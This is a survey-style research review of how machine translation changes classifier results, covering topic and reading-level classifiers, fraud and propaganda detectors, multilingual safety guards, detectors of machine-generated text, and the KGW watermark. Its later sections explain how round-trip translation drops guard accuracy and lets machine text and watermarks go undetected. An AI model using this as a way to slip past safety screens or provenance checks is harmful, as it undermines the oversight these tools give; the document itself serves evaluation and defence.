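| Glot500 | 14% | 14% | 11% | 19% | 18% | 14% |

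The choice of model mattered more than the language group. On SIB200, the best models lost 11% to 15% of their correct predictions, and the smallest Goldfish models lost 33% to 37%. With XLM-R large, losses in high-, medium- and low-resource languages differed by at most four percentage points, and medium-resource languages did slightly worse than low-resource ones. mBERT lost more than twice as many correct predictions in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones.

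The low-resource group in this comparison is easier than low-resource languages in general, because it contains only languages with enough text to train the largest Goldfish model. Two of its eight entries are Norwegian and Norwegian Bokmål, which use the same test sentences. Lent's results for the full set of 70 languages add 21 low-resource ones, although each model's average still leaves out languages missing from its training data. In the full set, the rate for XLM-R large on low-resource languages rises from 13% to 19% on SIB200 and from 20% to 27% on Taxi1500, while the rates for high-resource languages barely change.

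These results also cover only one pivot language, Zulu. A round trip through Zulu with a compact translator probably damages sentences more than one through French would. Lent asked speakers of eight languages to check whether the labels still applied, but only for a separate test that replaced single words. Some of the changed predictions in the round-trip test may therefore be correct responses to sentences whose topic had become unclear.

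### Why the flip rate overstates the loss of accuracy

Lent's rate leaves out the sentences that a classifier got wrong at the start, and a round trip can correct some of those. Let A be the classifier's accuracy on the original texts, f the share of its correct verdicts that become wrong, and g the share of its wrong verdicts that become right. Then:

accuracy after the round trip = A × (1 − f) + (1 − A) × g

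loss of accuracy = A × f − (1 − A) × g

Lent measured f, the share of correct predictions that become wrong after round-trip translation. The loss of accuracy is smaller than f because correct predictions are only part of the test set and some wrong predictions become right. The loss equals f multiplied by A, the accuracy before translation, minus the share of the test set that changes from wrong to right.

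The correction is larger for weaker classifiers. On SIB200 in high-resource languages, XLM-R large had an accuracy of about 0.89 and an f of 0.11, so it lost about 9.8 points before any gains. The smallest Goldfish model had an accuracy of about 0.42 and an f of 0.33, so it lost about 13.9 points. If a tenth of each classifier's wrong predictions became right, XLM-R large would gain back 1.1 points and the Goldfish model 5.8, for net losses of 8.7 and 8.1 points. The weaker model would then lose slightly less accuracy despite having three times the flip rate.

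The value of g in this example is an assumption, because Lent's test did not include the wrong verdicts. But a classifier that guesses at random shows how much the two measures can differ. With seven equally common topics, it is right one time in seven. If it guesses again after the round trip, six-sevenths (86%) of its correct verdicts become wrong, while its accuracy stays at one in seven.

Weak classifiers have high flip rates partly because some of their correct verdicts were lucky guesses, which almost any rewording will undo. The flip rate still measures how often a correct verdict will change, and it sets an upper limit on the loss of accuracy. Comparing models also requires their accuracy on the original texts.

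### Reading level

Reading-level classifiers estimate how difficult a text is for a learner. They suit this kind of test because translation tends to replace rare words with common ones. *COMPLEXITYMT* (Imperial, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses the six levels of the Common European Framework of Reference for Languages, from A1 for beginners to C2 for the most advanced learners. It numbers them 1 to 6, so a shift of −1 means that a text has become one level easier.

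The test material was 515 documents in Dutch, English and French and 1,000 single sentences in Arabic, English, French, Hindi and Russian. Five systems, including GPT-5.4 and Google Translate, did the round-trip translation. Translation lowered the documents' reading level by an average of 0.16 to 0.31 levels, depending on the system. Two other classifiers with different designs also showed a downward shift on a quarter of the material.

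That figure compares the returned text with the text in the pivot language, so it does not measure the effect of a round trip. The classifier may assign higher levels in one language than in another, and the results for Russian sentences suggest that it does. The shift was about −0.6 levels when Russian was the source language and about +0.6 when it was the pivot, and most of the shift disappeared when the researchers compared texts in the same language.

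An appendix to the paper compares the original text with the text after round-trip translation. For documents, four of the five systems left the average level almost unchanged. Tower-7B, a small model built for translation, lowered it on every route, by as much as 0.63 for English documents translated through French. So the pivot-language versions must have received higher levels than the originals, and the second translation brought the level back down. The change could come from the texts themselves or from how the classifier treats each language.

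Results for sentences were more mixed. English sentences came back 0.21 to 0.41 levels easier with every system, while French, Russian and Hindi sentences came back slightly harder with most of them.

An average shift can also hide flips, because moves up and down cancel out. Even without translation, the labels are far from exact. Imperial and colleagues ran two of their classifiers on the same translated texts. The two agreed on the exact level for 66% of the texts and were within one level of each other for 97%. A flip between neighbouring levels is therefore weak evidence that a text has become easier or harder.

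### A classifier retrained on the returned text

All the tests above use a classifier trained on untranslated text. In *Beyond surface form*, Phelps, Wilkens and colleagues (2025) instead asked whether the information needed for a diagnosis survives translation. They used Brazilian Portuguese transcripts of 139 people telling a story from seven pictures, 23 with Alzheimer's disease and 116 without. They translated the transcripts into English and back, and trained a new classifier on each version.

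Macro-F1 was 0.616 on the original Portuguese, 0.640 on the English and 0.634 on the Portuguese translated back from English. The classifier recognised 28.3% of the patients from the original transcripts and 33.0% from the back-translated ones. The researchers read the back-translated transcripts and found them more fluent than the originals, especially those of the patients. They had expected greater fluency to remove useful signs of the disease, but suggest that it may instead have removed distracting features and made differences in meaning easier to detect.

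The gain is too small to support that explanation. With 23 patients, the rise from 28.3% to 33.0% amounts to about one more patient recognised. Averaging ten training runs reduces the effect of chance in training, but every run used the same 139 people. Retraining also removes the main difficulty a round-trip test is meant to measure, because the classifier can learn patterns in the translator's output. A clinic that fed translated transcripts to its existing classifier could still see a large loss. The experiment suggests that translation left most of the useful information in the text, although a macro-F1 near 0.62 means the classifier was using little of it in the first place.

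### The measurements side by side

The table lists the three kinds of result separately because none of these studies gives enough detail to convert one into another. Changes in accuracy and F1 are in percentage points. The reading-level result is an average shift in level, so it fits none of the columns.

| Study and task | Round trip | Change in accuracy | Change in macro-F1 | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
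| *The Impact of Indirect Machine Translation on Sentiment Classification*: customer comments | French, Spanish and Japanese through English | −0.9, −0.4 and −9.0 | – | – |
| Chew and colleagues, 2023 sample: tweet sentiment | 16 languages through English | −0.41 | – | – |
| Chew and colleagues, 2025 sample: tweet sentiment | 16 languages through English | −1.33 | – | – |
| Wiśniewski and Czudy: 22 emotions | English through five European languages | – | −2.9 to −4.9 | – |
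| Chew and colleagues, 2023 sample: topic clusters | 14 languages through English | – | – | 22% with two clusters, about 40% with ten or more |
| Lent: topics in SIB200, XLM-R large | 45 languages through Zulu | – | – | 11% to 15% of correct verdicts |
| Lent: topics in SIB200, smallest Goldfish models | 45 languages through Zulu | – | – | 33% to 37% of correct verdicts |
| Phelps and colleagues: Alzheimer's disease, classifier retrained | Portuguese through English | – | +1.8 | – |

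## How much do detectors of harmful or false content lose?

In published tests, detectors of propaganda, fraud, fake news and unsafe requests lose anywhere from almost nothing to more than 40 points of F1. Most of these tests use one-way translation or cross-lingual transfer, in which researchers train a classifier on texts in one language and test it on another. Both designs change the language the classifier reads, so neither measures the loss from round-trip translation. Some researchers also retrain the classifier on the translations, which can hide part of the loss.

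Hate-speech researchers who use round-trip translation often do so to make training data. *Hate Speech Targets Detection in Parler using BERT* (2023) translated posts from the social network Parler into five languages and back with MarianNMT, a free translation library. It discarded the Russian and Chinese versions because many of the translations had failed. In a robustness test, errors on those failed translations would have lowered the classifier's score.

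### Small losses on translation into English

Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *SWARM*, tested seven propaganda classifiers on one-way translation into English. They collected 2,183 documents in nine languages that search engines had returned for queries about 20 narratives common in Russian state media. They ran each classifier on the documents in their source languages and in English machine translation. The task is to decide whether a document supports a narrative, for example that sanctions against Russia mainly hurt the EU. About 18% of the documents do.

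| Classifier | F1 on source-language text | F1 on English translation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| SetFit | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| XLM-R | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Logistic regression on embeddings | 0.48 | 0.47 |

The first four are language models that received only instructions, and the other three were trained on labelled documents. No score differs by more than 0.02 between the two versions, and neither is consistently better.

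The labeling may have made results on the translations look better, because the human coders read the English versions. If a translation lost the sentence that endorsed a narrative, the label changed too, and the loss did not lower the classifier's score. The scores also combine all nine languages, so a loss in Hindi, which has only 17 supporting documents, would hardly affect them. About a tenth of the documents were originally in English and needed no translation.

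The classifiers' main difficulty is probably distinguishing documents that endorse a narrative from those that only discuss it. On the English versions, GPT-5-nano found 76% of the supporting documents, but 35% of its flags were false alarms, often on documents that only discussed a narrative. Human coders tended to make the same mistake. Translation probably contributes little to this difficulty, because whether an article endorses a claim usually depends on more than one word, and the language models could read up to 12,000 characters of each document.

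In *Lost in Translation*, Mischinger, Hughes and colleagues (2025) also found little difference when classifying posts from underground forums where offenders trade tools and advice. They translated the posts into English with GPT-4 and trained separate classifiers on the originals and the translations, so they tested one-way translation with retraining. In the first task, identifying the type of crime, F1 fell from 0.85 on the originals to 0.84 on the translations for Spanish and rose from 0.91 to 0.92 for German.

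The German result is weak evidence because, by the paper's count, 352 of the 377 German test posts were about currency exchange. A classifier that always chose that label would have been right 93% of the time, the same accuracy the trained classifier had on the original posts. The Spanish test posts were more varied, and the drop in accuracy there amounts to about three posts out of 303.

One of the researchers also relabelled 300 translated posts in each language. These labels matched those of the native-speaking annotators for 89.6% of the Spanish posts and 96.3% of the German ones. Some mismatches may be ordinary disagreement between annotators.

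In the second task, the classifier had to pick out posts containing links, internet addresses or file fingerprints that security services list as malicious. Translation cannot change the correct label, which depends on the link or file and not on the wording. Across 11,160 posts in five languages, F1 was 0.89 on the originals and 0.88 on the translations. Recall stayed at 0.89, while precision fell from 0.90 to 0.87.

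False alarms increased more than that small fall in precision suggests. If two-thirds of the test posts were malicious, as in the full dataset, the classifier wrongly flagged about 20% of harmless posts in the original languages and about 27% in translation. F1 barely changed because harmless posts were the minority. The two versions also used different models to represent the text, so translation may not be the only cause.

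### Fraud messages in Chichewa

The loss was clearer in a study of Chichewa, a low-resource language spoken in Malawi and neighbouring countries. Taylor and Robert (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Detect Fraudulent SMSs in Chichewa*, gathered 126 fraudulent text messages and a set of normal ones. They added variants, for instance by replacing words with synonyms, until they had 338 of each. Human translators and Google Translate each produced an English version of the whole set. Taylor and Robert then trained seven classifiers on each version, so this study also tested one-way translation with retraining.

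On this balanced set, the effect of machine translation on F1 for the fraud class ranged from a loss of 0.02 to a gain of 0.04. The researchers then added 148 normal messages from phone companies, such as balance statements. On this extended set, every classifier's F1 was 0.03 to 0.11 lower on the machine translations than on the Chichewa messages. With human translation, the change ranged from a loss of 0.06 to a gain of 0.01. The table gives the errors of two classifiers with default settings on the extended set.

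| Classifier | Text | F1 for fraud | Frauds missed | Normal messages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Chichewa | 0.94 | 9% | 1% |
| Random forest | Human translation | 0.93 | 8% | 4% |
| Random forest | Machine translation | 0.89 | 19% | 1% |
| Naive Bayes | Chichewa | 0.94 | 2% | 7% |
| Naive Bayes | Human translation | 0.88 | 5% | 14% |
| Naive Bayes | Machine translation | 0.83 | 11% | 17% |

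After machine translation, the random forest missed twice as many frauds and raised no more false alarms. Naive Bayes got worse in both respects.

Google Translate's less consistent wording may explain part of the difference in results between the two translations. In the main set, it used 2,142 distinct words, while the human translators used 1,580. These classifiers weigh individual words, so they learn more easily if the same Chichewa phrase is always translated the same way. Google Translate also made mistakes, such as turning an offer to borrow airtime into an offer to "rent units".

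The numbers are very small. The random forest's missed frauds rose from six to 12, so a few different messages could have changed the result. The researchers also say they enlarged the collection before splitting it into training and test messages, so variants of one message may have ended up in both sets. That would make the test easier in every version and could hide some of the loss.

### Detectors trained on English and tested on other languages

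Cross-lingual transfer measures how well a detector works in a new language, without translating the test texts. In *PhishLLM*, Meléndez, Ptaszynski and Masui trained six models on English emails and tested them on machine-written Japanese emails, about 61% of which were phishing. Macro-F1 ranged from 0.37 to 0.54, and only one model beat the score of about 0.49 expected from tossing a coin for each email.

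When a tenth of the training emails were Japanese, macro-F1 rose to between 0.76 and 0.89. These scores may overstate how quickly the classifiers learned to recognise Japanese phishing. The paper's counts suggest that two specially trained language models generated all the phishing emails, while the standard versions of those models generated all the legitimate ones. A classifier could then score well by detecting which model generated an email. Some phishing emails also ended with a note that they were only examples. The paper does not give the same classifiers' scores on English emails, so the size of the loss is unknown.

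Lucas, Murtagh-White and colleagues (2026), in *BLUFF*, measured cross-lingual transfer on about 201,000 samples of real and fake news in 78 languages. They trained ten models on English and tested them on 20 high-resource and 58 low-resource languages. Average macro-F1 was 0.819 for the high-resource languages and 0.720 for the low-resource ones, a gap of 9.9 points. The gap ranged from 1.9 points for LaBSE to 18.5 points for XLM-V.

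The paper's abstract gives a larger figure, a degradation of up to 25.3%. This is the absolute difference in points for a single model, XLM-100, on a harder task with eight classes, where macro-F1 was 0.535 in high-resource languages and 0.282 in low-resource ones. The relative loss is 47%. The 9.9-point average is more representative for classifying content as real or fake.

Neither figure compares the same texts in two languages. The high- and low-resource groups contain different articles, and the gap between them leaves out any loss they share when the models are used on languages other than English. The gap can also be small when detection is poor. The language model Llama-3.1-8B, given only instructions, scored higher in low-resource languages (0.614) than in high-resource ones (0.544), but most of the trained models scored much higher than it did in both.

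Training on all the languages together reduced the average gap to 3.7 points. Lucas and colleagues then tested models trained this way on 28 other collections of false and genuine news. The best model, mDeBERTa, had scored 0.983 in high-resource languages and 0.904 in low-resource ones on *BLUFF*'s own texts, but it scored 0.651 and 0.595 on the outside collections. Both scores fell by more than 30 points, which is more than any gap between the language groups in the real-or-fake test. The models had evidently learned features of their training collection as well as signs of false news.

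### Classifiers that screen prompts and answers

Safety classifiers, often called guards, screen what people ask a language model, what the model answers, or both. A common way to test them in several languages is to translate an English test set. PolyGuardPrompts, a large example, has about 29,000 pairs of prompts and answers in 17 languages. It combines human-checked machine translations of the English collection WildGuardMix with some natural multilingual conversations.

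*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents two guards that read only the prompt. Average F1 on PolyGuardPrompts is 0.861 for the guard with 0.8 billion parameters and 0.880 for the one with 4 billion. The developers also give results by language group, which they describe as a separate internal evaluation. These results appear to come from PolyGuardPrompts too, because the overall scores are identical and the group results average to them if the groups contain that benchmark's 17 languages. In that case, the "Indic" group is Hindi alone and the "Southeast Asian" group is Thai alone. The table uses this assumption.

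| Languages | Small guard: F1 | Harmful prompts missed | Harmless prompts flagged | Larger guard: F1 | Harmful prompts missed | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.871 | 0.3% | 22.1% | 0.903 | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Ten European languages | 0.898 | 1.0% | 16.2% | 0.916 | 1.3% | 12.7% |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 0.864 | 1.4% | 22.5% | 0.886 | 1.9% | 17.6% |
| Arabic | 0.859 | 2.0% | 22.9% | 0.882 | 2.6% | 17.8% |
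| Hindi | 0.662 | 5.8% | 68.5% | 0.670 | 9.3% | 60.7% |
| Thai | 0.666 | 8.7% | 62.7% | 0.684 | 12.0% | 52.6% |

The small guard's average F1 is only one point below its English F1, but its F1 in Hindi and Thai is about 21 points lower. Most of that loss comes from false alarms. If about 43% of the prompts are harmful, which would make the error rates and F1 scores consistent, the extra missed prompts alone would lower F1 in Hindi from 0.871 to about 0.84, while the extra false alarms alone would lower it to about 0.69. Someone writing to a chatbot in Hindi would mainly notice that the guard blocked harmless questions.

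On the same test, the small guard's false-alarm rate was 22.1% in English and lower in the European languages. The developers instead compare its rates in other languages with an English rate of 4.3% from other benchmarks, which makes every other language look far worse than English.

The cause of the Hindi and Thai results is unclear. *HaloGuard 1.0* attributes them to a shortage of harmful examples in the training data, but its figures do not support this. Harmful prompts made up 28.7% of the Indic training data and 30.1% of the Southeast Asian data. The guards did much better in European languages and in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, where the shares were lower (26.7% and 25.4%, respectively).

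For an earlier version of the guard, the developers translated only the harmful training prompts, so it learned to associate non-Latin scripts with harm. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. The developers then translated harmless prompts as well. Chinese and Arabic now have about the same false-alarm rate as English, so script alone can't explain the remaining errors.

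The developers also used a language model to check whether translated training prompts had kept their harmful intent. In an Amharic trial, it rejected 29 of 30 translations that manual review found accurate. A tester who used such a checker to confirm labels in a low-resource language could throw out nearly all the valid positives.

African languages caused larger losses for a wider range of models. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) started from English questions written by 155 experts, including health workers, teachers and lawyers, in six African countries. Language models turned each question into a policy of five to eight rules and two conversations, one where a chatbot follows the rules and one where it breaks them. Google Translate translated the policies and conversations into ten African languages. The guard has to decide whether the chatbot followed the policy.

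The researchers tested 15 models in three scenarios. In the first, both the policy and the conversation are in English. In the second, only the conversation is in an African language, and in the third, both are. The table gives F1 for seven of the models, five guards followed by two general-purpose language models.

| Model | All English | African-language conversation, English policy | All in an African language |
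|---|---|---|---|
| NeMoGuard 8B | 0.369 | 0.018 | 0.014 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 0.583 | 0.605 | 0.609 |
| DynaGuard 8B | 0.821 | 0.678 | 0.754 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 0.973 | 0.849 | 0.783 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 0.951 | 0.815 | 0.520 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 0.985 | 0.876 | 0.765 |
| DeepSeek-3.1 671B | 0.984 | 0.831 | 0.806 |

The seven general-purpose models all scored above 0.94 in English and lost between 18 and 30 points when both the policy and the conversation were in an African language. The 120-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss-safeguard lost 43 points, more than twice as much as the 20-billion version. Translating both the policy and the conversation, instead of the conversation alone, helped DynaGuard but hurt most of the other models.

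PolyGuard's F1 rose slightly, but its scores are too low for it to count as robust. If half the conversations break the rules, giving the same answer every time can produce an F1 of 0.67, which is higher than PolyGuard's score in any scenario. On such a set, NeMoGuard's F1 of 0.014 would mean that it recognised less than 2% of the positive class. For most of the other models, F1 alone cannot show whether they missed more violations or raised more false alarms.

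Abdullahi and colleagues scored the translations automatically and dropped any pair of policy and conversation in which either text scored 70% or less, a cut-off they had set with the help of native speakers of four of the languages. This left only 98 of 388 pairs in Igbo and 39 of 144 in Nyanja (also called Chichewa). The filter makes it less likely that bad translation explains the losses, but it also means that the three scenarios don't cover exactly the same conversations, and that Swahili, Ewe and Zulu count for more than Igbo or Nyanja.

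### Why some losses are small and others large

The studies differ in the direction of translation and in whether the classifier had training examples in the language of the test.

| Study | Design | Task training in the test language | Difference in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tonneau and colleagues | One-way, into English | Three of seven classifiers | At most 2 points, in either direction |
| Mischinger and colleagues | One-way, into English | Yes | About 1 point, in either direction |
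| Taylor and Robert, extended set | One-way, Chichewa into English by machine | Yes | 3 to 11 points lower |
| Meléndez and colleagues | Transfer, English to Japanese | None in the English-only condition | Unknown |
| Lucas and colleagues, real or fake | Transfer from English | None for most languages | 2 to 19 points between high- and low-resource languages |
| *HaloGuard 1.0*, small guard | Mostly one-way, out of English | Yes | From 3 points higher to 21 points lower |
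| Abdullahi and colleagues, general-purpose models | One-way, out of English | None | 18 to 30 points lower |

Losses were smallest when researchers translated texts into English, and most of the largest losses occurred when the detector had to switch from English to another language. As with Chew and colleagues' tweets, switching to English can offset some of the damage from translation, but a detector working in Igbo or Thai doesn't have that advantage.

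The guards' mistakes also suggest that the worst errors come more from the detector than from the translator. Softened translations would lead a guard to flag fewer prompts, but the small guard flagged harmless prompts three times as often in Hindi as in English. People had checked the translations, so the guard's handling of Hindi is a likelier explanation than translations that made that many harmless prompts look dangerous.

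The Chichewa study best isolates the translator's effect because it includes both human and machine translations of the same messages into English. The random forest missed 8% of frauds in the human translations and 19% in the machine translations, so translation quality mattered even after retraining. The messages averaged about 15 words, much shorter than the web documents in *SWARM*. Their length may have added to the loss, but none of these studies tested it separately.

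The Japanese emails and *BLUFF* suggest that training in the test language helps, but it does not guarantee good results. The *HaloGuard* guards performed poorly in Hindi and Thai even though they were trained on both.

The losses in the table are not comparable. *BLUFF* uses macro-F1, while *SWARM* and the Chichewa study use F1 for the harmful class, and the share of harmful texts also varies. In the forum study, where two-thirds of the posts were malicious, an increase in the false-alarm rate from about 20% to 27% lowered F1 by only one or two points. If 18% of the texts were harmful, as in *SWARM*, the same increase would lower F1 by more than six points. A fair comparison would need the rates of missed harm and false alarms for every language, which few of these studies provide.

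The results are also only a rough guide to round trips. If English prompts were translated into Hindi and back, the guard would classify English text both times, so it might lose much less than 21 points. A round trip that started in Chichewa would add a second translation, back into Chichewa, which machines translate less well, and the loss could exceed the 3 to 11 points that Taylor and Robert measured.

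## How do detectors of machine-generated text respond to translation?

Translation affects detectors of machine-generated text more directly than it affects detectors of fraud or propaganda. A fraudulent message is still fraudulent when reworded, but a detector of machine-generated text relies on which words the writer chose and how predictable they are, and translation changes both. *DetectRL-X* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 of these detectors in eight languages. After round-trip translation, the best lost about two points of F1 and others lost more than 50.

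### Statistical and fine-tuned detectors

Most statistical detectors use a language model to estimate how probable each token (a word or part of a word) was, given the text before it. Language models favour probable tokens, so their text usually scores higher than human text. DetectLLM-LRR also uses each token's rank among the model's predictions, and Binoculars compares the results of two language models. GECScore and ReviseDetect have a language model correct or revise the text, and measure how much it changes.

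Fine-tuned detectors are general-purpose language models, such as XLM-R and mDeBERTa, that researchers have trained further on texts labelled as human or machine-written. The researchers do not specify which features the models should use, so the models can learn any regular difference between the two classes, including accidental ones.

The margin by which a statistical detector separates machine text from human text can be narrow. Wu and colleagues report an average log-probability per token of −1.83 for machine text and −2.24 for human text, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 16% and 11%. The best threshold was −2.00, so the average machine text was 0.17 above it. A translator that replaces some expected words with less expected ones can easily lower the average by that much.

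### What is the correct label for a translated text?

Suppose a student writes an essay in Kazakh and has a language model translate it into English. The student developed the argument, but the model produced the English wording. A teacher who wants to know who did the thinking would call the essay human, while a developer who wants to keep machine-written English out of a training set would call it machine-generated. Asking annotators to relabel the essay can't settle this, because the teacher and the developer mean different things by the label.

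Labeling a translation is less of a problem if a machine wrote the original, because the translation is then machine-made on either view. *DetectRL-X* avoids the dispute by translating only the machine texts. Its results therefore measure how many machine texts a detector misses after translation, but not how often it would flag people's own writing that they had put through a translator.

The benchmark also has a task with a third class for human text that a language model has polished, expanded or condensed. Wu and colleagues consider such text generally acceptable, whereas institutions often restrict text that is entirely machine-generated. A machine translation of a person's essay might fit in this class, but the benchmark includes no such translations.

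Unlabelled translations can also get into the human texts in a test set. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), a study of detectors on Kazakh text, takes its human samples from public texts dated before 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. This cut-off excludes ChatGPT's output but not machine translation, which is much older. About a third of the human passages the researchers sampled were defective in some way, and they warn that those resembling machine translation may not be human-written. If a detector flags one of these, the test counts it as a false positive, though the detector may be right.

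### Losses by detector

*DetectRL-X* uses 144,000 human texts published before 2022, including news, novels, academic writing and web pages, and an equal number generated by four language models, among them GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. The translation model mBART then translated the machine texts into a pivot language and back. The pivot was English for seven languages and Chinese for English.

The benchmark reports macro-F1 at two thresholds, both set on training data. The "best" threshold maximises recall minus the false positive rate. The strict threshold allows a false positive rate of 1%, which suits uses such as checking student essays, where a false accusation is serious. Neither threshold is adjusted to the translated texts, so a new threshold might recover some of the lost F1.

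With equal numbers of human and machine texts, random guessing gives a macro-F1 of about 50%, and labeling every text the same way gives 33%. The table shows macro-F1 for ten of the detectors. It omits Log-Likelihood and RepreGuard because their round-trip results are identical to those of Log-Rank and Lastde++, apparently through a copying error.

| Detector | Best threshold: unaltered | Best threshold: round trip | Strict threshold: unaltered | Strict threshold: round trip |
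|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Statistical* | | | | |
| Log-Rank | 67.2% | 41.6% | 39.9% | 34.4% |
| DetectLLM-LRR | 69.1% | 43.7% | 17.8% | 34.6% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 54.2% | 44.9% | 42.4% | 35.7% |
| Lastde++ | 39.0% | 50.0% | 33.5% | 34.6% |
| Binoculars | 75.9% | 60.6% | 59.8% | 42.5% |
| GECScore | 83.2% | 29.0% | 61.7% | 29.7% |
| ReviseDetect | 82.4% | 6.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| *Trained classifiers* | | | | |
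| Biscope | 92.9% | 65.9% | 83.7% | 42.6% |
| XLM-R | 99.95% | 97.6% | 99.5% | 97.2% |
| mDeBERTa | 99.96% | 97.7% | 99.5% | 97.2% |

Wu and colleagues report in the text of their paper that detectors average an F1 of 58% after back-translation, meaning the full round trip. This matches the average for the four detectors they analyse by language: DetectLLM-LRR, Binoculars, GECScore and mDeBERTa. These four average 82% on unaltered text, so they lose about 24 points on average, ranging from two for mDeBERTa to 54 for GECScore. Rewriting by a paraphrasing model lowers F1 the most. The paper gives an average of 39% for it, although the scores in the appendix average 33% for these four detectors.

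GECScore's 29% is worse than giving every text the same label. The detector must have missed almost all the translated machine texts and flagged some human texts as machine-generated. This is probably because language models make few grammatical mistakes and mBART adds some, so the translated text needs about as much correction as human writing. If heavy correction were a sign of machine text, as the paper's appendix describes it, translation would have made the machine texts easier to detect.

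ReviseDetect's scores are probably not macro-F1. A macro-F1 of zero would mean that every label was wrong, whereas the F1 of the machine class is zero whenever a detector flags no machine text. If 6.9% is the F1 of the machine class, ReviseDetect recognised at most about 7% of the machine texts after the round trip.

Fast-DetectGPT lost only nine points, but it started barely above chance. Lastde++ gained 11 points, which brought it only to chance.

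The strict threshold matters most to someone who has to avoid false accusations. If the detectors flagged 1% of the human texts in the test set, the scores imply that Biscope recognised about 69% of machine texts before the round trip and 9% after it. Binoculars fell from about 30% to 9%, and mDeBERTa from nearly all to about 95%.

The two fine-tuned classifiers did very well, but this test may have been easier than real use. Only the machine texts had been through mBART, so a detector could have kept its performance by recognising traces of translation. Relying on those traces would have produced false positives if the human texts had been round-trip translated too. Translating both classes would show how much the classifiers relied on them.

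### Losses by language

The next table breaks down the macro-F1 scores of three detectors at the best threshold. Binoculars' scores on unaltered text come from the paper's test across generators, which has the same overall result of 75.9%. In the paper, mDeBERTa scores above 99% in every language before translation.

| Language | Binoculars, unaltered | Binoculars, round trip | DetectLLM-LRR, round trip | mDeBERTa, round trip |
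|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 75.6% | 59.3% | 38.5% | 98.8% |
| Chinese | 68.7% | 64.7% | 37.4% | 93.7% |
| English | 64.5% | 61.1% | 32.7% | 99.0% |
| French | 81.5% | 63.3% | 48.3% | 98.9% |
| German | 78.4% | 57.4% | 41.1% | 99.7% |
| Portuguese | 81.0% | 57.8% | 41.6% | 96.0% |
| Russian | 79.9% | 67.0% | 46.5% | 99.5% |
| Spanish | 75.4% | 48.7% | 56.7% | 97.1% |

Binoculars lost 27 points in Spanish but only three in English, where it had been weakest before translation. The languages rank differently for the other detectors. After the round trip, Spanish was the worst language for Binoculars but the best for DetectLLM-LRR. mDeBERTa and XLM-R both did worst in Chinese, where XLM-R scored 91.0%. These results don't support a general ranking of languages by how well detection survives translation. English is also hard to compare with the other languages because it had a different pivot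 language.

### Using another round trip to recognise translated text

A round trip can also be used to test whether a text has already been machine-translated. Nguyen-Son, Thao and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Translated Text Detection Through Text Similarity with Round-Trip Translation*, used this approach because a translator changes its own output less than it changes text it hasn't translated before. Kopanov and Atanasova later saw an extreme form of this when Google Translate's sentences stopped changing after about five passes.

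The researchers measured change by edit distance, here the number of words inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one version into the other. In their example, an English sentence that Google had translated from Russian ended in "tremendous significance". A further round trip through Russian changed only "tremendous" to "great", so the distance was 1. For the original English version of the sentence, the distance was 5.

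The difference appears only if the tester uses the right translator and language. When the researchers sent the same two sentences through German, the distance was 6 for the translated sentence and 4 for the original, the opposite order. Their detector, TSRT, therefore works in several steps:

1. For each combination of translator and language, the researchers train a separate classifier on original and translated texts, each together with its own round-trip version.
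2. To check a new text, TSRT sends it on a round trip with every combination.
3. It selects the combination that changed the text least, which is probably the one that produced it if the text is a translation.
4. The classifier for that combination decides whether the text is original or translated.

The main test used English film reviews, averaging 19 words, and their round-trip versions. When the translator and language were known, TSRT's accuracy ranged from 85.2% to 90.2% across five translator-language combinations. A fine-tuned BERT classifier that read only the text itself scored 72.9% to 86.8%. TSRT's accuracy rose with length, from 83.3% for reviews under ten words to 97.0% for those of 30 words or more. Fourteen people who judged 100 of the reviews were right only 53.3% of the time.

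The paper's abstract gives an accuracy of 86.9% for text from a "strange" translator. In that test, TSRT only had to choose between the two combinations it had trained on, one of which was right. Accuracy fell to 81.5% when it had four combinations to choose from, including the right one, and to between 66.6% and 73.4% when Nguyen-Son and colleagues left the right combination out of training. A tester today would have to consider far more translators, including language models that may translate the same sentence differently each time.

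The method also can't settle the dispute over labels, because it estimates whether a translator produced the wording and would give the same result for a translated human essay as for a translated machine-written one. If researchers could guess which translator was used, the method might still help them find hidden translations among supposedly human texts, such as the suspicious Kazakh passages.

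### How well do watermarks survive?

A watermark is a statistical signal that a developer adds to a model's output so that a program can recognise it later. KGW, a widely used method, divides the model's vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" list before each token, based on the tokens just before it and a secret key. It then makes green tokens slightly more likely. Readers don't notice the difference, but anyone with the key can recreate the lists and count the green tokens.

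If a text has n tokens, g of them green, and the green list contains a share γ of the vocabulary, the strength of the watermark is:

z = (g − γn) / √(nγ(1 − γ))

For example, in a text of 200 tokens with γ = 0.5, chance alone would produce about 100 green tokens. A watermarked text with 140 has a strength of 40 / 7.07 = 5.7, which is above the commonly used threshold of 4. Translation replaces the tokens and the context that determined the lists. If the translation also had 200 tokens but only 104 green ones, the strength would be 0.6 and the detector would miss it.

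*Can Watermarks Survive Translation?* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect in a one-way test. The language models Baichuan-7B and Llama-2-7B wrote watermarked 200-token English responses to 500 prompts, and GPT-3.5 translated them into Chinese, Japanese, French and German. Besides KGW, the study covered the unbiased watermark, which leaves the model's token probabilities the same on average, and SIR, which chooses the lists based on the meaning of the preceding text instead of its exact tokens.

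The researchers compared the strength S of each watermark before translation with its strength Ŝ afterwards, using Pearson correlation and relative error. The Pearson correlation shows whether the texts with the strongest watermarks before translation still have the strongest ones after it. It is 1 for a perfect linear relationship and 0 for none. The relative error is the average of |Ŝ − S| / |S|, which is 0% if the strengths stay the same and 100% if they all fall to zero.

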